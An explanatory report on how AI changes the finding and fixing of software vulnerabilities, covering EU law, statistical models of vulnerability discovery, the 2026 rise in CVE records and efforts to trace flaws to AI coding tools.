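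But VulnCheck's list consists almost entirely of flaws with CVE records, which flaws in one-off sites seldom get, so it doesn't show that attackers ignore those sites. A theft from the guesthouse would not appear on the list even if the owner noticed it.

A little-known site gets almost no protection from its obscurity when the flaw is in a shared component, because an automated scan can find every site that has it. Censys scans the internet for web servers, reads the PHP version each one reports and updates its count of vulnerable servers every hour. An attacker can do the same, and the scan finds the guesthouse's server as easily as a bank's. Palmer's scan of Lovable sites similarly looked for one mistake across sites with many different owners.

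A flaw in a site's own code takes more effort to find, but AI has made that search cheaper too. At the token use and prices assumed earlier, one audit pass costs about $4 to $18, so a thief with $1,000 could search roughly 55 to 280 applications whose code is public. Private code is harder to search, so obscurity still gives the guesthouse some protection, mainly against flaws that exist only in its own code. That protection will shrink as searches get cheaper.

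### Repairing many programs at once

AI could make flaws much easier to fix. An agent can update a library, adjust the code that depends on it and run tests in minutes. Anthropic reports that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This evidence comes from a seller of AI models and covers only large companies. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

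Hosting companies can install patches for site owners who would never do it themselves. PHP's maintainers gave the largest web hosts the PHP2Shell fixes before the public release, which made thousands of small sites safer without their owners doing anything. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) thinks this early access probably prevented many break-ins, and reports that the expected mass hacking did not follow. He adds that the flaws were hard to exploit and that many servers remained unpatched at the end of October.

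App-building platforms could install security updates in the apps they host. Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 sites with the same vulnerable login library. If it emails the owners and 26% of them act, which is the fix rate Verizon found among organisations, 74,000 sites stay vulnerable. If it installs the update itself and breaks 1% of the sites, 1,000 owners have a problem, but the other 99,000 sites are no longer vulnerable. The platform could reduce the damage by updating a few hundred sites first and restoring the old version wherever the update fails.

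Flaws in each site's own code are harder to fix. A platform can't repair 100,000 missing ownership checks with one patch, because each site has different pages and different rules about who may see what. An agent would have to write a separate repair for each site, and some of those repairs would introduce new flaws, as they did in Surikov's experiment. Without tests written for the site, the platform might not notice the new flaws.

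### Who has to fix it

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of hardware and software they sell in the EU. Its reporting rules, which took effect on 11 September 2026, set deadlines for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities but not for fixing them. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

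The main product requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's working life. They must fix flaws without delay during a support period of at least five years, or less if people are expected to use the product for a shorter time. A company that sells an application it generated in a week would have the same duty as any other manufacturer. Many may not realise this, as Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

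The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) exempts software supplied outside any commercial activity and open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. A free app can still count as commercial, for example if its maker requires users' personal data in order to profit from that data. The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, such as foundations that support software for commercial use. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, states that stewards must report exploited flaws only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

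Kevin Roose's lunch app would therefore be exempt if he gave it away. The guesthouse's booking site probably falls outside the Act too, because the owner runs it for his own business and doesn't supply it to anyone as a product. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, still requires him to protect his guests' data and, in most cases, to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it. Under both laws, the reporting deadlines run from when somebody becomes aware of the problem, and the owner of a site that leaks data without visibly failing may never find out.

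## Statistical methods for measuring vulnerability discovery

The number of vulnerabilities people find in a program depends on how many it contains and how hard they look. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and researchers find each one at an average rate of 0.1 a year. The chance that they find a particular vulnerability within a year is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%, so the first year's count is about 9.5. If five times the effort raises the rate to 0.5, the chance is 39% and the count is about 39. The code is the same in both cases, but someone who sees only the counts might conclude that the program has become four times worse.

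The number of Firefox security fixes jumped in this way in April 2026, when Mozilla searched existing code with AI models, but the problem is much older than AI search. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that factors outside the software affect the discovery rate much more than the software's quality does. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities at Mozilla and in the web server Tomcat rose and fell with the number of fixes. More vulnerabilities may have drawn in more people, or having more people may have led to more fixes.

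Later counts can help separate the two explanations. A program with 413 vulnerabilities and the original level of effort would also produce 39 discoveries in its first year, but its count would then fall much more slowly.

| Year | 100 vulnerabilities, five times the effort | 413 vulnerabilities, original effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 14 | 32 |

A fast decline in new discoveries suggests that few vulnerabilities are left, but only if people keep searching equally hard. If half the researchers lose interest after the first year, the number of discoveries falls just as it would if the vulnerabilities were running out.

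### Fitting a curve to past discoveries

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for the total number of vulnerabilities found by a given time after a program's release. Researchers adjust its parameters to match the discoveries so far, then use it to estimate how many more will be found.

The exponential model, which reliability engineers call the Goel–Okumoto model, gives the expected number of vulnerabilities found by time t after release as N × (1 − exp(−λt)). N is the number of vulnerabilities in the program and λ is the rate at which people find each one. The examples above use this formula. The discovery rate is λN × exp(−λt), which is highest at release and falls afterward.

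In practice, discovery often starts slowly. The usual explanation is that new software has few users and researchers know little about it (The Register, 2006). Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya allowed for this with an S-shaped curve, in which the number of vulnerabilities found by time t is B / (BC × exp(−ABt) + 1). B is the total number that people will eventually find, A controls how fast they find them, and C sets the starting point, which is B / (BC + 1) at t = 0.

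Under the S-shaped formula, the rate of discovery at any moment is A × (number found) × (number not yet found). Discovery is slow at the beginning, when few flaws have been found and researchers are still learning how the program works, and slows again at the end, when few flaws are left to find. It is fastest when people have found half of B.

A curve fitted to the first 30 months of Firefox 3.0 has B = 183, C = 0.078 and A = 0.001. These rounded values imply about 12 vulnerabilities at the start, a peak discovery rate of about 8 a month after some 15 months, and a total of 173 by month 30, with only ten more to be found after that.

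Alhazmi and Malaiya's effort-based version replaces calendar time with use. The formula becomes B × (1 − exp(−λE)), where E is the total use so far, for example in user-years, and λ is the rate at which people find each vulnerability per user-year. Suppose B is 100 and λ is one per million user-years. If the program has 100,000 users in its first year, 500,000 in its second, a million in its third and 200,000 in its fourth, the yearly counts are about 10, 36, 35 and 4. The running total follows an S-shape over calendar time only because the program gained users and then lost most of them.

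How much a program is used is a rough measure of how much effort goes into searching it for flaws, because popular programs attract more researchers and attackers. AI search weakens this link between use and effort. A formula that measures effort by use predicts no discoveries in a program that nobody has used yet, but an AI auditor could find several flaws in it in an hour.

### How the models performed on browsers

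People who proposed a model usually tested it on a few products they chose themselves. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) independently tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari.

The researchers first had to decide what to count as a vulnerability. One memory flaw in Firefox 13 appears as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). They therefore used up to five definitions of a vulnerability for each browser. They also treated each release separately, because a new version of Firefox could differ from the previous one in 30% or more of its code.

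A model can fit a finished history well and still be useless for prediction. To guard against this, Nguyen and Massacci refitted every model for each month of a release's life, starting with the sixth, which gave them 4,063 histories. A model's score was the share of histories it fitted well plus half the share where the result was inconclusive. They rejected models that scored below 0.5. They also fitted each model to the data up to a given month and checked it against later months.

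| Model | Total found by time t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At + B | Best for the first 12 months |
| Alhazmi–Malaiya | B / (BC × exp(−ABt) + 1) | Best from month 13 to month 36 |
| Weibull and folded normal | Two other S-shaped curves | Possibly adequate from month 13 to month 36 |
| Musa–Okumoto | β₀ × ln(1 + β₁t) | Possibly adequate for the first 12 months |
| Exponential | N × (1 − exp(−λt)) | Possibly adequate for the first 12 months, mostly below 0.5 after month 15 |
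| Rescorla's quadratic | At²/2 + Bt | Rejected |
| Anderson's | K × ln(t) + C | Rejected |

Even the Alhazmi–Malaiya model matched only 39% of 3,895 histories well. It was inconclusive for 38% and failed for the rest. All the models scored below 0.5 by about the fourth year, and none could predict two years ahead.

The scores are better for ranking the models than for judging how accurate any of them is. Nguyen and Massacci applied a standard statistical test to running totals, but the test requires independent observations, and each month's total includes the counts from all earlier months.

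Anderson's formula is the k/t law from the reliability models, written as a running total. Nguyen and Massacci take its failure as evidence that security and reliability follow different laws. They may be right, but the test measured time in months since release, while the k/t law measures it in hours of testing or use. If the number of people searching a browser for flaws changed from month to month, the formula could fail when time is counted in months and still hold when it is counted in hours of searching.

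The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with old releases. Nobody looks for flaws in Firefox 2 any more, so new discoveries in it are by-products of work on later versions. A flattening curve may therefore show only that people have stopped searching that release. In *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, an earlier test of six models, Nguyen and Massacci (2012) found that discoveries in long-lived software sometimes levelled off and later began to climb again. They suspected that newer versions had inherited much of the code, so people who searched the new versions found flaws in the old ones too.

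### Does searching use up the supply?

If a program has a limited number of vulnerabilities, each one that maintainers fix leaves fewer for attackers. Rescorla doubted that this effect was large enough to justify publishing vulnerabilities. Once a vulnerability is public, attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Publication is worthwhile only if a malicious person would probably have found the flaw anyway and exploited it in secret first.

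Rescorla writes this condition as p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv is the cost of attacks while the flaw is secret, and C_pub is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. If the secret attacks would add 20% to the cost of the public ones, p has to be above 83%. But if a program has so many vulnerabilities that years of searching hardly reduce their number, p for any one of them is close to zero. The calculation changes if maintainers can fix a flaw without revealing it.

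Rescorla tested whether the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking, using data from ICAT, the forerunner of the NVD, on 1,678 vulnerabilities in widely used programs. He looked closely at Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant fall in discoveries per quarter. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

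An exponential curve fitted to the combined data implies that half of the vulnerabilities are found within about 2.8 years. (Rescorla's own figure is 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) He thinks even this slow decline is exaggerated, because programs released near the end of the study were too new to contain old vulnerabilities, which makes old vulnerabilities look scarcer than they are.

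Rescorla says only that he can't rule out a constant rate, because failing to detect a decline doesn't show that there was none. The fitted trend was downward in three of the four systems, but there were too few discoveries per quarter to distinguish a slow decline from chance. ICAT also often omitted older versions with the same flaw, so many vulnerabilities were probably older than they appeared.

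In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter collected better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They merged the project's own records with four public databases and found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. They then read old versions of the source code to find when each one entered the code. Eighty-seven of the 140 were already in version 2.3, the first release in the study.

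Reports of these 87 older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The margins of error, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. The trend test Rescorla had used showed a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability models, one of which met their standards for fit and prediction. According to that model, the expected rate of reports fell from one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities.

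The 67.6% figure is less certain than the decline itself. The total in the successful model, Musa–Okumoto, rises without limit, so there is no natural maximum from which to calculate a percentage. Ozment and Schechter also counted several flaws as one when a supplier fixed them in a single update, which they warn may make the supply of flaws appear to shrink faster.

The study did not measure search effort either, so it cannot rule out that researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's old code. But at least 61% of the lines in the 2005 version had not changed since version 2.3, so a flaw in the old code was usually a flaw in the current product, and people still had good reason to look for it. The study is fairly good evidence that a careful project can reduce the number of vulnerabilities left in its code, but weaker evidence about ordinary projects.

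Ozment and Schechter found that it took at least 2.6 years for half of the original vulnerabilities to be found, which is similar to the 2.8 years implied by Rescorla's curve. The two studies disagree mainly about whether the decline is real. Ozment (2005) presented cases in which different people had found the same vulnerability. Linux's maintainers now receive duplicate reports of AI-found flaws every day, which also suggests that p, the chance of rediscovery, is not close to zero, at least for flaws that current models can find.

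Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. Vulnerability density fell in both programs as they aged. The density in newly added code showed no clear trend, so the improvement came from repairs to old code rather than from developers writing safer code.

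Shi and colleagues also estimated residual vulnerabilities by counting, for any past date, the flaws that were in the code then and that maintainers fixed later. The average was 3.86 per million lines in OpenBSD and 45.94 in Firefox. The researchers acknowledge that this method misses flaws nobody had found by the end of the study in 2020, which makes recent versions look safer than they are. The undercount can be large, since Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 alone, some of them 15 or 20 years old. That is about a quarter of the number of Firefox vulnerabilities in the whole study.

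### New searchers find different flaws

The studies of OpenBSD and Firefox treat searching as a single activity, but who searches also matters. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 bug bounties on HackerOne. Their data included every rewarded report and its date.

The number of flaws found in a bounty programme grew in proportion to the number of searchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many searchers had about 12.6 times as many discoveries. Individual searchers soon ran out of ideas within one programme, where a searcher's tenth discovery was about 70 times rarer than a first. Across all 35 programmes, a tenth discovery was only about 11 times rarer, so searchers did better by moving to a new programme than by staying.

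Running a bounty programme for longer increased discoveries much less than adding people did. Weekly discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme that runs ten times as long finds about four times as many flaws.

Maillart and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from Brady and colleagues. Each searcher has particular skills and habits, and so tests the software under slightly different conditions. After finding the flaws those skills can reveal, a searcher makes little further progress, but a newcomer may find another flaw quickly.

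The data don't prove that recruiting more searchers causes more discoveries, because well-known companies with generous rewards and many flaws in their software would attract many searchers anyway. The researchers also had no record of how long anyone spent searching, and some of the fall in reports over time came from people leaving. In their simplest analysis, each new bounty programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing programme. A decline in a company's reports may therefore mean that its software is safer or that its searchers have gone elsewhere.

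*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) used the bounty data to compare people with simple fuzzing. In its model, the discovery rate after t weeks is C/t^α, where C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly a searcher runs out of new flaws to find. If α is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit, and if it is below 1, the total keeps growing for as long as there are flaws left.

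α was between 2 and 4 for fuzzing and about 0.4 for the crowd of people. Lohn and Jackson estimated C at about 85 for a fuzzer tested on the video software FFmpeg and about 6 for a typical bounty programme. The estimate for FFmpeg corresponds to an α of 3, so the fuzzer would find about 43 bugs after the first week, however long it ran. The crowd would find about 100 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years. These totals compare different software, and not all the fuzzer's bugs were vulnerabilities, but they show that finding bugs quickly at first does not reliably predict the eventual total.

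A tenfold increase in speed would therefore add almost nothing to the fuzzer's discoveries in the long run, but it would give the crowd about four times as many in the same period. Lohn and Jackson warn that an AI searcher with a low α might never run out of flaws to find and would keep giving attackers new ones to exploit.

Both studies predate current AI models. A hundred runs of one model may behave more like one person working for longer than like a hundred different people, because the runs share the same training. A second model, or a person with unusual experience, might then find more new flaws than another hundred runs would. Researchers could test this by comparing how many new flaws each option finds in the same program for the same cost.

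### What rare results reveal about missing ones

Ecologists who survey insects in a rain forest catch many common species but miss many rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, which has a similar problem. Each test counts as a caught insect, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a route through its code or a particular crash, counts as a species.

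The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour. It divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests have produced eight such behaviours, the estimate is 8/10,000, or 0.08%.

This works because only eight of the 10,000 tests showed a behaviour that none of the others did, so a test picked at random has an 8 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. The next test has almost the same chance of showing something new, provided it comes from the same source.

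At a chance of 0.08% per test, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 tests a second would find something new almost every second. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants the chance to be no higher than one in 100 million. The formula doesn't estimate how many behaviours are missing, for which ecologists often use Chao's estimate. It squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If four behaviours had appeared exactly twice, the estimate would be 8² / (2 × 4), or eight missing behaviours. This is closer to a minimum, because some behaviours may be so rare that the sample gives no sign of them.

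The method is most useful when testing has found no vulnerabilities. That doesn't prove the program is safe, but the Good–Turing estimate puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a vulnerability, since a vulnerability would count as a new behaviour. The estimate can also help testers decide when to stop. Böhme notes that Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects gave each project about the same amount of computing time, although testing stopped revealing new behaviours in some within hours but continued to do so in others for days.

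Böhme checked the estimates on six open-source programs, running the fuzzer AFL for a total of 8.2 months of computing time. They were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of tests grew. These results were not guaranteed, because the theory assumes random sampling, while AFL bases new tests on earlier ones that produced something interesting.

The estimate applies only to the kind of test that produced it and to behaviours that the testing tool can distinguish. On the guesthouse's site, a million tests with random booking dates would bring the estimated chance of finding new behaviour close to zero, even though none of them tried to open another guest's record. Even if a test did open one, the tool would record nothing unusual unless someone had specified which guest each booking belonged to.

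### The rising cost of each new discovery

Adding machines helps a fuzzer find known kinds of bugs faster, but finding more of them takes disproportionately more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but the number of machines had to grow exponentially to find a steadily growing number of extra bugs within a fixed time.

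Suppose one machine finds 20 bugs in a day and every doubling of machines adds five. Two machines find 25, four find 30, and 1,024 find 70. The 1,024 machines could find the same 20 in under a minute and a half, but finding five more bugs in a day would take another 1,024 machines.

Other experiments fit this pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and another in which the number of bugs found grew in proportion to the code reached. Together, these results imply that each tenfold increase in running time yields about the same number of additional bugs.

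*UltraFuzz* (2020) questions the rule that twice the speed takes twice the machines, because its fuzzers sped up by a factor greater than the number of machines when they shared their work efficiently. It does less to challenge the claim that finding further bugs takes exponentially more computing power, because even a large gain in speed is equivalent to only a few extra doublings of that power.

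Böhme and Falk's result applies when every machine runs the same fuzzer, so it doesn't predict what happens when someone switches to a different method. For example, AI models found flaws in parts of Firefox that fuzzers had tested for years. A defender who has run a fuzzer on 1,024 machines is well protected against an attacker who runs it on one, but perhaps not against an attacker who asks an AI model to read the code.

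### Two auditors and what neither found

Two independent searches of the same program can give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one auditor finds 30 vulnerabilities and another finds 24, of which 12 are the same. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If her 24 are also 40% of all the vulnerabilities, the total is 60. In general, the estimated total is the first count times the second, divided by the number in common. Together the two auditors have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different vulnerabilities, so about 18 are still undiscovered.

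Even if every assumption holds, chance makes this estimate imprecise. With only 12 vulnerabilities in common, the true total could be anywhere from about 42 to 75. False alarms inflate the estimate because two auditors rarely report the same one. If six of each auditor's findings were false, the corrected counts would be 24 and 18, still with 12 in common, and the estimated total would fall from 60 to 36.

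The calculation also assumes that flaws the first auditor found are no easier for the second to find than other flaws. This assumption fails when the auditors have similar blind spots. Suppose the program has 100 vulnerabilities, and 40 of them break an unstated rule that neither auditor thinks to check. Among the other 60, the auditors find 30 and 24, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 60 vulnerabilities, with 18 unseen. In fact 58 are unseen, and the auditors' results give no sign of the 40 that break the unstated rule.

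Differences in how hard flaws are to find have a similar effect. Both auditors find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimated total is smaller. Two AI models may have learned from much of the same public code and may miss the same flaws. This is more likely if the same model also wrote the program, as Claude Code often had in the audit by Deng and colleagues. An estimate based on two AI auditors is therefore best treated as a minimum.

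Auditors who specialise in different flaws have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. In Andročec's test of six pairs of applications, only 12 of the 75 confirmed flaws were found by more than one method. Capture–recapture would estimate many undiscovered flaws from such a small overlap, but the overlap is small partly because a scanner and a simulated attack look for different things. The ideal pair of auditors, such as an AI model and an experienced person who each examine the whole program, would both be able to find every kind of flaw but would search differently.

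### Measuring a program with ten users

Suppose ten employees each use a small program for an hour a week. In a year, they would use it for about 520 hours and might report no vulnerabilities, which would leave no data for fitting a discovery curve. Nguyen and Massacci required at least six months of data for browsers with millions of users, and even then the models often failed. The effort-based version would need a discovery rate borrowed from other software, which could be very different.

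The Good–Turing estimate is more practical because it uses the number of tests instead of the number of users, and a coding agent can run 10,000 tests overnight. To cover access control, somebody would first have to write down who may see which records. The agent would then have to log in as several users, request each other's records and record every wrongly granted request as a distinct result.

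Capture–recapture is unreliable for one small program because auditors find so few flaws in it. The vulnerable applications in the audit by Deng and colleagues had a median of six flaws. If one auditor found four flaws and another found three, with two in common, the estimated total would be six. With one in common it would be twelve, and with three it would be four, so a single disagreement over whether two reports describe the same flaw could double the estimate. A company that hosts thousands of such programs could add up the counts and estimate the average number of flaws missed per program, although that estimate would still be too low if auditors tend to miss the same flaws.

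For a single program, the most useful measure is the number of new, confirmed flaws each further search finds, recorded with who or what searched and for how long. If one AI model finds five flaws, a different model then finds two more, and a person then finds no others, the owner has some reason to think few easily found flaws remain. Three more runs of the first model would be weaker evidence of this.

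A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a flaw had one existed. The program's owner, or the company that hosts it, can test this by having an agent make a private copy and remove the ownership check from ten pages. If the auditor finds nine of the ten flaws, it will probably miss about one in ten similar flaws in the real program, though ten pages are too few for a precise estimate. If it finds only three, finding nothing in the real program is only weak evidence that it has no such flaws.

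## What public vulnerability counts show about generated code

The number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026. The increase shows little about generated code, because flaws in most generated applications never get a record, and a record seldom identifies who or what wrote the faulty code.

### How a flaw gets a CVE record

Only a CVE Numbering Authority may assign a CVE number and publish the record. Many are software makers that cover their own products, and others are open-source projects, researchers or bug-bounty companies. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose scope best fits the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, tells another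 authority to assign one.

An authority should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. It should not assign one for a product that was never publicly available, which excludes most tools that companies build for their own staff. Some authorities have stricter rules. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria* require the flaw to be in publicly released software, not only in a development version.

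The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* would have excluded the guesthouse's site because they limited CVE numbers to software that customers install or control. The authorities that assign the numbers can no longer refuse one just because the software runs online, and they have a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. The missing ownership check might therefore qualify today, but somebody would have to find it, publish it and ask for a number. Few people would bother, since records are mainly used to warn other users to update, and only the owner can repair this site.

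One record can also cover many sites. Palmer found inadequate database rules in 170 Lovable projects, and they share a single CVE record.

A rough calculation shows how much the catalogue could be missing. The 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited had an average of 5.9 confirmed vulnerabilities each. If Lovable adds about 11,000 live applications a day and they are equally flawed, two days of new applications would contain about 130,000 vulnerabilities, more than the catalogue gained between January and mid-November 2026. At a tenth of that rate, reaching the same total would take less than three weeks. In August 2026, CISA warned US government agencies in a directive that the catalogue is not comprehensive, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

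### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists every CVE record. NIST used to try to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every record. NIST (2026) reports that it added these details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Submissions had risen 263% since 2020.

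Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws affecting federal systems and flaws in designated critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). Other records wait indefinitely unless somebody asks NIST to analyse them. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

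A small generated application will rarely fall into any of the three groups. The change also makes it harder to compare years, because a researcher who counts severe flaws by NIST's own scores will see fewer after April 2026, even if the software has not improved.

### Totals and forecasts for 2026

The catalogue gained roughly 40,000 records in 2024 and 48,185 in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). The 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November by VulnCheck's count, which stood at 100,222 that afternoon, but the website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Such differences are normal. Computer Weekly (2026), for example, gives a 2025 total of 49,972.

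Most of the growth came after June. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 14,633 records from January to March, and AhnLab's *Vulnerability Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) counted 20,701 from April to June. Subtracting both from VulnCheck's total leaves about 64,900 for the next four and a half months, or roughly 14,500 a month, compared with about 4,900 a month from January to March. The three sources may count slightly differently, but not by enough to explain a threefold rise.

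Forecasters expected far fewer records. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, predicted 59,427 for the year, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In May, Gamblin projected 65,632. Trend Micro puts FIRST's mid-year forecast at about 66,000, while SecurityBrief (2026) reports a figure close to 70,000. By mid-November the total was 43% to 53% above these later forecasts. If the pace since July continues, the year's total will be around 120,000, just above the top of FIRST's February range.

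Gamblin found that vulnerability records from January to April 2026 were 46% above FIRST's forecast, but he used a yearly forecast of 43,757 instead of the published 59,427. Scaling his monthly forecasts up to match the published total reduces the excess to about 8%.

### Why the count rose

Gamblin attributes the early growth mainly to two organizations that assign CVE numbers. GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was assigning CVE numbers to flaws already listed in its database. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other authority has claimed, published 837, up from 26. Many of these new records describe flaws that were already public.

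The number of authorities is growing too. The CVE Program announced 23 new ones in *CVE Announce* (2026). New authorities don't always mean more records, because they may take over work from existing ones. MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the programme, published 29% fewer records in early 2026 as more makers numbered the flaws in their own products.

These changes probably can't explain the increase in the second half of the year. GitHub and VulnCheck together published about 1,300 records a month from January to April. To account for the extra 9,600 a month since July, they would have had to publish more than eight times as many.

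The increase more likely comes from people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that such searches cause most of it. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) describes a chart by the research group Epoch AI. In the chart, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

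The catalogue can't confirm Bressers's estimate, because the CVE rules forbid naming the finder or the tool in a record's description, and the separate credits field is optional. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited only 442 records to Anthropic, less than half a percent of the year's total. If AI search caused most of the growth, people outside Anthropic must have done most of the searching.

The amount of software and the attention it gets have grown more slowly. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that many open-source projects are only now receiving sustained scrutiny. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth sped up in October 2022, before coding agents existed. So something other than AI was increasing the count, though this doesn't rule out a second acceleration in 2026.

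Looser criteria for assigning numbers probably contributed little to the recent jump. Authorities now have to consider hosted services and are told to assign a number when in doubt, but the revision history lists neither rule among the changes since May 2024. An August 2026 revision added guidance on insecure default settings, but the jump had already begun.

FIRST's researchers don't think the increase reflects a broad decline in software quality, according to SecurityBrief. They are probably right about most of the increase, since AI searches have found many flaws in old code. But a count of records isn't enough to rule out that new code is also getting worse.

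### Tracing a vulnerability to an AI tool

Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software and Security Lab (SSLab), tries to find the records in which an AI tool introduced the flaw. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The program collects advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities, including CVE records) and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
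2. An AI model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was and which files matter.
3. A standard tool called git blame identifies the earlier commit that last changed the faulty lines.
4. The program checks that commit for marks left by any of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author or a bot's email address.
5. The AI model judges whether the marked commit really introduced the flaw, and the program drops the case if it did not.

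Step 3 works best when the fix replaces a faulty line. A fix for the guesthouse's site would add a missing check, so there might be no faulty line to trace. SSLab acknowledges that git blame sometimes picks the wrong commit and that the AI model can get borderline cases wrong.

The Radar found about 18 cases in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. Of these 74 cases, 14 were critical and 25 were high severity, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, later showed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories. Its coverage ended on 24 March 2026, before the surge in CVE records.

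Monthly cases rose almost sixfold between January and March, while Gamblin's count of all CVE records rose only 38%, so a general increase in records can't explain the rise. It could reflect more AI-written code or closer attention to a few projects. Five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard came from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

### Missing signatures and a missing denominator

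The Radar can recognise AI code only if the tool left a mark. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told Georgia Tech that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of its cases partly because they leave the clearest marks. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, but one marks 90% of its commits and the other 30%. The Radar could find up to 90 cases for the first and 30 for the second, although the two tools are equally risky.

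Marking does seem to vary this much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined branches (separate lines of work on a project) whose names suggested a particular agent. It found positive evidence that the agent was involved in 98% of the branches named after Copilot, 95% for Codex, 49% for Cursor and 42% for Claude. Some of the remaining branches may have been people's own work. Code that a programmer accepts as a suggestion while typing often leaves no mark, and merging several commits into one can erase their marks.

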